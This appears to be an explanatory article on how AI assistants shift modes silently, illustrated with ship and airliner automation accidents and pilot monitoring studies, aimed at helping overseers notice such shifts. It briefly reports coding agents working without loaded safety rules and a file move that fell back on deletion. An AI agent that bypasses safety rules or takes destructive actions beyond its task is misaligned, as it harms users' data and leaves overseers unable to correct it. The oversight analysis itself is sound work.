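# Detecting silent mode shifts in AI assistants

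## What is a mode, and when is a change of mode silent?

In the study of how people work with machines, a mode is a state in which a system responds to the same input differently than it would in another state. A universal remote control has several modes. The same buttons work a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box, and a selector button determines which one responds. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a person who starts a film on the recorder, gets a phone call and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still in recorder mode and "mute" is a television command. The buttons look the same in every mode and there is no display, so the person has to remember which selector they pressed last.

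AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have modes. An assistant can get worse, change how it pursues a task, or be given a task it cannot do, while its answers read as well as before. A silent shift is a change in a system's behavior or reliability that nothing alerts its overseers to. An overseer is anyone responsible for noticing and correcting the system's failures, whether a user, reviewer, operator or auditor. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on airline cockpits.

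### Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

A mode error is an action that would have been right in one mode but is carried out while the device is in another. Pressing "mute" was one example. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) quotes the psychologist Donald Norman's recipe for such errors: let people do something one way in one mode and a different way in another. Sarter and Woods, who studied airline pilots, treat mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that gives one action several meanings.

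Mode confusion is the false belief behind the error. The operator thinks the automation is in one mode while it is in another. This belief can last a long time before anything exposes it. Degani once set a car's cruise control to 40 miles an hour on a rainy night, then pressed the accelerator to keep up with faster traffic and drove at 60 for some ten miles. The cruise control stayed engaged, but nothing in the car showed that it was. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the pedal, expecting the car to slow down for the bend. The cruise control took over again when the speed fell just below 40, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was empty at that hour.

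Andre and Degani drew this system as a set of states and transitions. They found five levels of control between fully manual and fully automatic. The driver makes every transition except one, the return from manual override to automatic control when the speed falls to the set value. This is an uncommanded change, a mode change that the system or its surroundings cause and that the operator does not directly select. The switches sit in the same positions whether the cruise control is only on or is engaged and overridden. A driver who understood the system perfectly but did not remember the last transition therefore could not tell what would happen when they took their foot off the pedal. A mode annunciation is a display or sound that indicates which mode is active, and this car had none for the engaged cruise control.

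The jolt on the ramp was an automation surprise, which occurs when automation does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. Writers on aviation often treat automation surprise and mode confusion as the same thing. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe), for example, lists them as two names for one class of problem. The difference matters for detecting a shift because the surprise comes later than the confusion. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) shows the delay with a toy machine that has four modes, only three of which are in the user's mental model. If the user enters *a* four times, the machine outputs *x, y, z, x*, as expected. If the user enters *a, b, a, a*, the user still expects *x, y, z, x*, but the machine outputs *x, y, z, z*. The machine and the mental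 model diverge at the second input, but the user cannot find out until the fourth.

Their formal definition treats the user's expectations as a specification and the machine as an attempt to implement it. REQ is the machine's behaviour, and REQᴹ is the user's mental model of that behaviour. SENSE is how the user perceives behaviour, and SENSEᴹ is how the user believes they perceive it. An automation surprise occurs if and only if SENSE(REQ) is not a refinement of SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ), which means that the machine, as perceived, either does something the mental model rules out or fails to do something the model requires. Mode confusion, in their usage, is the same mismatch when it is relevant to safety. So a difference the user cannot perceive causes no surprise, and neither does an outcome the user has knowingly left open.

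### From the wrong button to the missed intervention

Early research on mode error dealt with word processors and similar devices, which did nothing until someone typed. A confused user had to act before the confusion could do harm, so mode errors were errors of commission. Sarter and Woods argue that cockpit automation changed this. The Flight Management System, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed path from takeoff to landing, gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Mode annunciations, which earlier systems showed in one fixed place, were spread across several displays. The system could also change mode without a command, either on reaching a programmed altitude or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration.

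Even a pilot's own command could have a hidden effect. On the aircraft that crashed at Bangalore in 1990, selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target switched on a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores programmed altitude limits. Farther from the target, the same selection would not have changed the mode by itself. A pilot who did not realise how close the target was had no reason to check for a mode change. A related difficulty, which Mauro and colleagues describe, is that the altitude at which an aircraft switches to capturing its target varies with its speed and height, the crew cannot set it, and only some cockpits announce it.

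Once such a system is running, it can carry out long sequences of tasks alone, and a wrong mode may have no visible effect for a long time. The operator then has to notice that something is wrong and step in, so the typical error becomes one of omission, a failure to intervene. Sarter and Woods call the ability this requires mode awareness, which means tracking and anticipating what the automation does. Pilots need to anticipate because they do not watch the annunciations continuously. They have to predict when a transition is due and look at the right display then, so they don't look for transitions they haven't predicted. Sarter and Woods base their argument on pilots' reports from airline service, observation of pilots in training, and a simulator study with twenty airline pilots, whose difficulties mostly stemmed from lost mode awareness and gaps in their understanding of the modes.

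Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, add that crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays. The plane flies past the point where it should have begun its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time left to recover. They write that the potential for surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of it, and its feedback is weak. AI agents, assistants that carry out a chain of actions instead of giving a single answer, meet the first of these conditions by design. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, says that an agent that keeps working without input at every step leaves users fewer chances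 to intervene before its actions take effect.

### The parts of an AI assistant that can act as modes

An assistant is built around a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, describes how this works in Claude, Anthropic's model. Software splits the input into pieces called tokens and turns each into a number. From these numbers, the model uses billions of fixed values, called weights, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the code fragment "const x = await", the token "fetch" gets a high probability and "banana" almost none. The software picks from the likeliest tokens, adds the choice to the text and repeats the computation, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. Training sets the weights, and nothing a user types afterwards changes them.

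A model with fixed weights can still have modes because the user's message is only part of its input. The model also receives instructions from the provider and from project files, along with the context, which includes the conversation so far and any files or search results. The same question can get a different answer under a different instruction or with a different file open, and that is enough to meet the definition of a mode.

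Reasoning effort is also part of the input. The setting affects how much visible reasoning (text that an overseer can read) a model writes while working towards an answer. According to Hallie, it also affects how many files the model reads, how much it checks and how far it carries a task before returning to the user. Anthropic trained the model to respond to the setting, and the software does not enforce it as a limit. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives the default as "high" on most of the company's models but "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. A user who switches models and leaves the effort at its default may therefore change the effort level too.

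The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about coding agents that behaved in ways their users did not expect. One user had put safety rules in a project subfolder, and the harness loaded them only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. When the agent edited files through typed system commands instead, it worked without the rules, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. The agent thus had two modes, one with the rules and one without, and the user knew only about the first. In 17 of the 30 episodes, a control existed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Yan chose well-documented public cases, so the figure does not show how common such failures are.

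Many services also have a router, a component that chooses which model answers. According to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026), the automatic setting in its programming assistant chooses a model based on the complexity of the request and which models are available at that moment, so the same question may go to different models at different times. Users can see which model answered by hovering over the response. When OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT that could switch models from one message to the next, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Both disclosures are weak mode annunciations because they reach only users who think to check.

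Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a change of mode that the user can see. When an automatic safety check flags certain requests, a less capable model answers, a notice appears in the conversation, and a label on the response names the model. The change is still uncommanded. Text the user never typed, in a file or a search result, can trigger it, and the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Routers can also act on a quota. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro is moved automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. A provider can also make a mode silent on purpose. Anthropic did this with some limits on Claude Fable 5, then apologised and, as Fortune (2026) reported, decided to make them visible.

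### Degradation, strategy change and the competence envelope

Silent shifts come in three kinds. One is degradation, which is performance below the system's own normal level on the same kind of task. For example, a programmer might ask an assistant for similar changes to a program every week, and one week the effort setting is lower than usual. The assistant may skip a relevant file or leave the tests unrun, which Hallie gives as typical signs of too little effort rather than too little ability. The resulting code may well work, so a single answer is poor evidence of degradation, but over many such requests more of the code will be faulty.

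In a strategy change, the system uses a different method, or pursues a different aim, than its overseers assume. In one of Yan's episodes, a coding agent's command to move files fell back on deletion when the move failed. Such a change can happen without any loss of skill, and some changes of method are improvements. The danger is that the overseer keeps supervising the original task, here moving files, when the system is now doing something else.

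The competence envelope is the range of tasks and conditions in which a system is reliable enough for its use. A system can leave its envelope without changing if the task changes. For example, a model's weights contain nothing about a programming library released after its training ended, so when asked for code that uses the library, the model may confidently call a function that does not exist. Hallie explains such a call as a sequence that looks plausible from training patterns, not as a failed lookup. The model may have answered a question about an older library correctly an hour earlier with the same weights, effort and instructions, so a complete log of mode changes would be empty. The same model can use the new library's documentation if it is in the context, so the envelope depends on what the user supplies as well as on the model.

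These differences affect which comparisons are useful to an overseer. Comparing today's results with last month's on the same tasks can reveal degradation. It will not help with a task that is new to the system, and it may miss a change of method that leaves the results looking similar.

### Modes without names

Engineers design flight modes, name them and keep them distinct. An aircraft is either in OPEN DESCENT or not, and a display can show which. Some modes of an AI assistant are just as distinct, such as which model a router has chosen, but many states of a language model are not. Even the named effort levels differ by degree. Anthropic describes "xhigh" as thinking more readily and more deeply than "high", and at every level the model can reason on one request and not on the next. A long conversation or an ambiguous instruction may alter behaviour in small steps, with no identifiable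 point at which the mode changed.

Bredereke and Lankenau view the system from outside and define a mode as a potential future behaviour, so two modes are distinct only if the system may later behave differently in some way relevant to safety. A mode in this sense needs neither a designer nor a name. Applied literally to a language model, the definition gives far too many modes, since each new sentence in a conversation can change the probabilities of what follows. Before building an indicator for an unnamed state, someone would have to decide which differences are relevant. That is fairly easy in a cockpit, because pilots and designers agree that a lit sign or a pressed button is an event. It is much harder to decide which differences between two well-written paragraphs should count. Meanwhile, a user who has learned to expect some variation in an assistant's answers has a mental model that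 few answers can contradict, and so may mistake a worse answer for normal variation.

Fluent text makes a change of mode harder to notice. A flight crew that has misread its displays can still see the aircraft fly through its target altitude, but the user of an assistant often has only the text. A language model produces fluent text by choosing likely continuations, whether or not the content is right. An invented function name looks right because it follows the patterns of real ones, and an answer based on two files can read as smoothly as one based on twenty. Because an agent's progress reports and closing summary come from the same model as its commands, a change of method may leave no trace in them.

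Providers also have reasons to make different modes seem alike. OpenAI wants a move from its fastest setting to higher effort to feel like the same model taking extra time, without a change of tone or style. That is a sensible aim for a product, but it would remove a cue that users might have noticed. Sarter and Woods recorded a similar loss in the cockpit, where new designs had reduced or removed the moving throttles and the noise that pilots had relied on to tell what the automation was doing.

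## How have ship and aircraft crews been misled by automation that changed mode?

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* sailed for 33 hours with its navigation system in a mode none of the officers had noticed. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), all the navigation equipment was working except one antenna cable.

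### A loose cable on the bridge roof

The ship's GPS receiver calculated its position from satellite signals, accurate to about 100 metres. The autopilot compared this position with a programmed route and corrected the steering for wind and current. At 12:52, fifty-two minutes after departure, the cable between the receiver and its antenna began to come loose and the signal failed. It returned at 13:09 and disappeared for good at 13:11. Investigators found that the cable ran unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where people occasionally walked, but they could not establish what had pulled it loose.

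Without satellites, the receiver switched by itself to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position by starting from the last known position and adding the distance travelled in the direction steered. It took the heading from the gyrocompass and the speed from an instrument called the speed log, but didn't account for wind and sea pushing the ship sideways. An east-northeasterly wind was pushing the *Royal Majesty* off its route, and Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* puts the error's growth at half a mile an hour. That is too little to notice from one hour to the next, but over 33 hours it comes to more than 16 miles.

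The receiver changed mode without a command and signalled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its screen displayed the letters SOL and DR. DR stood for dead reckoning, and SOL, short for "solution", meant that the receiver had no valid position from the satellites. The screen was about three inches high, and the letters were much smaller than the normal status information. The coordinates kept the same size and format. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so the officer on watch could spend most of a shift without seeing it. It had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

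The officers knew what SOL and DR meant. Every hour, one of them plotted the ship's position on a paper chart using coordinates from the screen that displayed those letters. Yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters before the grounding.

### Why two alarms did not sound

The receiver also sent its position to the autopilot. In Degani's simplified version, each message contained the device's name, the time, the latitude, the longitude and a marker reading "valid" or "invalid". After the cable failed, the marker changed to "invalid". Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any device using the position would read the marker. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had assumed that a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions and leave the fields blank if it had none. The autopilot's software ignored the marker, so the map on the main console switched from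 measured to estimated positions with no visible change.

The autopilot had two loud alarms of its own. One, the off-track alarm, sounded when the reported position was more than 200 metres from the programmed route. But the autopilot was steering to keep that same reported position on the route, so the ship's symbol stayed on the line and the alarm did not sound as the ship drifted west.

The position-fix alarm was meant to catch bad GPS data. The autopilot continuously estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if its estimate differed from the GPS receiver's position by more than 200 metres. While the satellites were available, the two positions came from different sources. After 13:11, the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with data from the same gyrocompass and speed log. Both positions then contained the same error, so the alarm could not detect it however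 far the ship drifted.

The officers had some reason to trust this alarm. Buildings in port or the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked part of the satellite signal, making the reported position jump about, which usually set off the alarm. The crew called this "chopping", and the company had moved the antenna four months before the accident to get rid of it. So the crew had learned to expect an alarm when the GPS had trouble. But when the signal vanished completely, the reported position moved smoothly and no alarm sounded. The NTSB calls the crew's habit a primary/backup inversion, a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry. The letters on the receiver were the primary indication of a fault and the alarm was the backup, but the officers relied on the alarm alone.

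The manual checks had the same weakness. The master, who commanded the ship, required the hourly plots and visited the bridge to compare them with the electronic map. The plots always matched the map because both used positions from the GPS receiver. An AI agent's summary of its own work can also fail as a check, because the summary and the work come from the same agent.

### The evidence that did not depend on GPS

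The ship also had a Loran-C receiver near the GPS receiver, which calculated positions from radio stations on land. The Loran-C gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned during the voyage. The second officer, on the last watch, treated it as a spare in case the GPS failed and did not use it to check the GPS position. The chief officer, on the watch before, testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. According to Degani, the ship was about 14 miles off its route by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two receivers.

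The first buoy should have exposed the error. The chief officer was expecting the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and at about 18:45 an object appeared on the radar at the expected time, bearing and distance. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the BA buoy, and the ship was by then about 15 miles off course. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye, and he saw no need to confirm it because the GPS showed the ship on its route. The radar did not depend on the GPS, but he had used the GPS to decide what the radar echo was, so the echo seemed to confirm the wrong position.

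The next buoy never appeared, but the second officer told the master that he had seen it. He explained later that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights and finally blue and white water ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lanes generally can't see. The second officer acknowledged each report, so he had evidently heard them, but he did nothing. The NTSB's explanation is that the map display was so convincing that it biased the officers' judgement of everything else.

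Two other instruments could have helped. The radar would have shown the island at a range of twelve miles, but it was set to six. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. An automatic log at the back of the bridge also recorded the failure, since it took its data from the GPS receiver. From 13:11 on the first day, the logged course alternated between 197 and 0 degrees while the ship was steering about 336.

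### *Marco Polo*: alarms that the crew acknowledged

The NTSB thought that an alarm that sounded until someone switched it off would have alerted the officers of the *Royal Majesty* soon after they left Bermuda. That is plausible, but in a more recent accident the crew heard alarms and still did not learn what had changed. On 22 October 2023 the ferry *Marco Polo* was sailing between the Swedish ports of Trelleborg and Karlshamn. At 02:00 local time a software fault set the date in one of its two GPS receivers back to March 2004. The electronic chart and the radars rejected that receiver's signal, and several systems sounded alarms repeatedly over ten minutes.

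The alarms came during a change of watch. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the departing officer knew that the receiver had lost its position, assumed that his replacement knew too, and left. A lookout told the new officer that one radar had no position, and the officer concluded that the fault was limited to that radar. But the electronic chart had switched to dead reckoning. Once the crew had acknowledged the alarms, the main signs of the switch were some yellow markings and a small sidebar label that had changed from "DGPS 1" to "Auto Manual DR". The chart showed the ship drifting slightly to the right when it was drifting to the left. In fog and darkness, the ferry gradually moved west of its route.

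At 05:13 the ferry struck a shoal, shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9. The master came to the bridge and checked the electronic chart, which showed the ship on its route. He ordered a turn towards the harbour, but from the ship's real position the new heading led to another shoal. Eleven minutes after the first grounding, the ferry stopped for good. The chart now showed it drifting in 30 metres of water, so the master decided it had lost propulsion, although the chief engineer said the engines were working.

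An hour later the master called the rescue centre. The operator looked up the ship's track and told him he appeared to be aground. The master replied that his chart showed deep water. He realised the chart was wrong only during a second call, when the centre asked him to check the position on paper. The operator's track came from the ferry's other GPS receiver, which fed the ship's identification transmitter and had worked correctly all night. A switch on the bridge could have connected that receiver to the electronic chart.

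The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) points to an even simpler check: measuring two distances on the radar would have given the true position, because the radar image itself was never wrong. Crews often discover mode confusion when the craft does something unexpected, but this crew hit the seabed twice and looked for a mechanical explanation, so overseers can't always count on unexpected behavior to reveal a mode change.

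### *Manawanui*: an autopilot mistaken for a breakdown

The officers of HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship, also blamed the machinery. On 5 October 2024 the ship was surveying the seabed close to a reef in Samoa. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* used the bridge recorder to reconstruct how the ship went from autopilot to manual control and back twice between 18:04 and 18:13. After the last change it was on autopilot with a heading of 340 degrees, towards land.

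At 18:14:47 the officer in charge of the ship's movements tried to turn right. The ship was in autopilot, so its thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in different directions, did not follow his controls. About a minute later he reported "no steering to starboard". He then ordered full power astern to stop the ship, but the thrusters kept pushing ahead. The ship sped up from about 6 knots and hit the reef at 10.7. Almost ten minutes after that, someone on the bridge asked about taking it "out of auto". The crew disengaged the autopilot and regained control of the thrusters, but could not get the ship off the reef. Everyone on board got away safely, and the ship sank the next day.

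In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the head of the navy said that the crew did not realise the autopilot was on and mistook the ship's lack of response for a thruster control failure. The Court found no evidence of any steering or control failure. The first step in the procedure for a thruster failure is to turn off the autopilot, so following it would have solved the problem despite the wrong diagnosis.

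The thrusters also moved differently in each mode. In autopilot, the starboard thruster steered while the port one stayed in line with the ship, whereas both turned in manual control. The Court used this difference to work out the mode from the recordings, but it would have been much harder to spot in the three minutes before the grounding, especially for someone who already believed the thrusters had failed. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists poor training and supervision among twelve contributing factors. The officer supervising on the bridge had not completed all the thruster courses.

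### Two airliners with their engines at idle

Crews have less time to recover from a mode change when their aircraft is about to land. An Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed on approach to Bangalore on 14 February 1990. It had gone into OPEN DESCENT, a mode that keeps the engines at idle, when a pilot selected a lower altitude. Indian investigators thought the pilot had probably meant to set a descent rate of 700 feet per minute but had turned the altitude knob to 700 feet by mistake. The aircraft lost speed in the attempt to stay on the approach path. The pilots recognised the idle descent before the crash but added power too late for the engines to respond. The crash killed 92 of the 146 people on board.

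A320 pilots could make similar mistakes in other ways. The NTSB cites the 1992 crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft displayed the two settings almost identically.

As Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 approached Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, its autothrottle, which controls engine power, changed mode without any input from the pilots. One of the Boeing 737's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, was reading minus 8 feet while the aircraft was still almost 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle used that reading and switched to the mode that idles the engines in the last moments of a landing. Both pilots' displays showed the mode's name, RETARD.

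The crew missed the change partly because they expected the engines to be at idle, as the aircraft had joined the descent path from above and needed to lose both height and speed. The engines behaved differently from what the pilots expected only once the speed fell below the value they had selected. Meanwhile the autopilot, which took its height from the other altimeter, was raising the nose to stay on the descent path. The stall warning sounded at about 460 feet. The crew pushed the thrust levers forward, but the levers went back to idle, and full thrust came only seconds later. By then the aircraft had stalled, too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

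### China Airlines 006: a fault that the autopilot hid

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it, without changing mode. On 19 February 1985 China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use the rudder in cruise. It turned the control wheel left instead and kept the wings nearly level.

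The crew concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to apply more and more correction to hold it level, until it had almost reached its limit. The main sign of this was the angle of the control wheel. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the correction stopped, and the aircraft rolled to the right and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control at about 9,500 feet. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured. The NTSB later grouped the accident with others in which pilots had failed to monitor their instruments during automated flight.

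When automation compensates for a fault, the crew sees the symptom later and has less margin left to deal with it. The level wings showed that the autopilot could still compensate, but not how close it was to its limit. An AI agent might similarly hide a broken tool by working around it and returning a normal-looking result after many failed attempts. The number of attempts could then give an earlier warning than the result.

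### The mechanisms

- The automation falls back on a poorer source of information, and its output looks the same as before (*Royal Majesty*).
- The crew silences an alarm without finding out how much of the system the fault affects (*Marco Polo*).
- The crew forgets which mode is active and takes its normal behaviour for a breakdown (*Manawanui*).
- A routine input also changes the mode, because of conditions the crew is not thinking about (Bangalore).
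- The display names the new mode, but its first effects are what the crew expects to see (Turkish Airlines 1951).
- The automation compensates for a fault until it runs out of room to do so (China Airlines 006).
- A check uses the same source as the thing it checks, so the two agree even when both are wrong (the position-fix alarm and the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty*).

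## Why do trained operators miss mode changes that are on display?

Accident investigators can usually tell what a display showed, but not where the crew was looking. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, points out that when a report blames inadequate monitoring, the only evidence is that the crew missed something. In a flight simulator, researchers can change a mode, record the pilot's eye movements and ask afterwards what the pilot knew.

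### An aircraft that stayed level

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens studied this with ten airline captains and ten first officers in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Each pilot flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the second pilot. An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked, and a test after the flight measured how well they understood the automation.

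One event involved vertical navigation (VNAV), the automation that manages climb and descent along the programmed route. In VNAV PTH ("path") mode, the aircraft starts down automatically at a calculated point. In VNAV ALT ("altitude") mode, it flies past that point without descending. The aircraft was cruising in VNAV ALT, so the pilot had to restore VNAV PTH before reaching the descent point. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that 4 of the 20 pilots had the right mode in time. Another nine looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation and did nothing, which suggests that the remaining seven never looked at it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and did not understand why it had not descended.

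The experimenters also falsified the mode display three times, twice for the pitch mode, which governs climb and descent, and once for the autothrottle. Mumaw and Billman say that, across the false displays and the wrongly set modes, very few of the pilots who looked at the information went on to correct the problem. They give no separate count for the false displays, so the result does not show whether a false display is harder to catch than a wrongly set mode.

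An eye tracker can show that a pilot did not look at the indicator, but it cannot explain why nine pilots looked and did nothing. The process can fail at four points: the operator may not look at the indicator, may look without noticing what it shows, may notice without understanding what it means, or may understand and still not act. Mumaw and Billman also include a separate stage for predicting what the automation will do next.

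### Not looking

The 747 pilots watched basic flight data such as airspeed and altitude far more than the mode annunciations. They often missed automatic mode changes, and often did not check that a mode they had selected had taken effect. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews and found that the crews followed the autopilot's status in various ways and relied little on the annunciations.

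Watching the flight data more than the mode display is reasonable most of the time, because airspeed and altitude keep changing and show directly whether the aircraft is flying as it should. But an aircraft cruising in VNAV ALT flies just as it would in VNAV PTH until it reaches the descent point, so a pilot who watches only the flight data gets no warning before then.

Jarvis describes a model of visual attention, called SEEV, that helps to explain why pilots look where they do. In one version, the probability that a pilot attends to a display is

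P = sS − fF + k(X × V)

where S is the salience of a change there, F is the effort of looking, X is the expectation of finding information and V is the value of that information. The small letters are weights. Since expectation multiplies value, a pilot who expects nothing new from a display has no reason to look at it, however valuable the information would be. Only salience can then draw the eye, and a mode annunciation is a few letters on a busy screen. An uncommanded change is therefore especially easy to miss, because the pilot has done nothing that would create an expectation. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009), a meta-analysis of 35 simulator studies, supports this part of the model. Whether pilots expected an event, and where it appeared, both had large effects on how often they missed it.

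With the autopilot on, a second pilot tends to watch and neglect the same instruments as the first. Jarvis tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews, with the autopilot on and off, over stretches of 375 seconds. When the crews flew by hand, the pilot at the controls spent 213 seconds on the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banking, climbing or descending, and the pilot monitoring spent 59. With the autopilot on, these times fell to 48 and 40 seconds, and both pilots shifted their attention to the navigation display, where they spent 53 and 51 seconds. Jarvis did not test whether the crews missed anything as a result, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a second overseer with the same habits adds much protection.

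### Looking without noticing

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* looked at the letters SOL and DR but failed to see them, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), people watched a video and followed one part of the action. Almost half failed to notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Mumaw and Billman argue that a pilot checking a setting can miss a wrong value in the same way, because the pilot strongly expects the right one and is focused on another task.

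Operators can also look at the instruments while thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman cite research in which people's performance on a monitoring task declined within 15 minutes. They also cite a study by Casner and Schooler (2015) in which pilots sometimes thought about unrelated matters when they should have been monitoring. The pilots could stay focused when they expected a short, important period, which helps with a planned change of altitude but not with a change nobody has predicted.

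A disappearing signal is particularly hard to notice. In their study of 20 pilots, Sarter and Woods switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet. The guidance symbols vanished from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display; Sarter and Woods did not time these delays precisely. Similarly, if an AI agent stopped running its tests, a line would be missing from an otherwise normal report.

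### Noticing without understanding

Sarter and Woods designed their study mainly to find out what pilots knew about the automation and whether they could use that knowledge in flight. Fourteen participants had airline experience on the Boeing 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor played the second pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers asked questions during quiet periods without stopping the flight.

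Just before takeoff, each of the 20 pilots was asked how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines towards takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting it, the levers move forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention the autothrottle. Three of them realised their omission when asked about it directly. The other four pilots disconnected the autothrottle at once, but one thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Thirteen pilots (65%) did not understand how the autothrottle controls the aircraft during takeoff.

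The pilots described this manoeuvre but did not fly it. Two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case", which could work. But Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots would do so in a real emergency, since someone who does not know the levers will move has no reason to hold them.

Only five pilots could name both of the main mode annunciations that should appear during the takeoff roll, and three could name neither. A pilot who does not know which annunciation to expect is less likely to recognise a wrong one. Seven pilots did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, which they would need to do quickly if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft.

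Experience did not remove these gaps. The 14 experienced pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, yet they did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. Sarter and Woods explain that pilots can get through ordinary flights with a few familiar methods, so they rarely meet situations that would expose a mistaken belief about the automation. When they do, its weak feedback may keep them from noticing the mistake. Some participants were therefore overconfident, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

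A gap in the operator's mental model also affects the earlier stages of detection, because a pilot who does not know that the automation can change mode in a given situation will not check for a change. Better displays and better training therefore depend on each other. Mumaw and Billman leave open whether the nine 747 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT missed the last three letters or read them correctly without knowing what the mode would do.

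### Understanding without acting

Three of the pilots who were asked the takeoff question knew how the autothrottle worked but didn't mention it until the researchers prompted them. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not apply when it is relevant. They propose that pilots practise using such knowledge in the situations where they will need it.

Pilots also entered new targets for the automation and then forgot to switch on the mode that would use them. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, nine times in total. Two of the 14 experienced pilots did it once each, so practice seems to help more with this error than with the gaps in understanding. The cockpit layout may have contributed, since pilots typed the targets into one panel and had to press the mode button on another.

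### Cues outside the crowded display

If pilots miss annunciations because their eyes are busy, a signal to another sense might reach them. Aaron Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested this with a small vibrating device worn on the wrist. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that 21 flight instructors took turns in a simulator. A third of them received only visual signals of uncommanded mode changes, a third only vibrations, and a third both.

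| Cue | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| Visual only | 83% |
| Vibration only | Nearly all |
| Vibration and visual | Nearly all |

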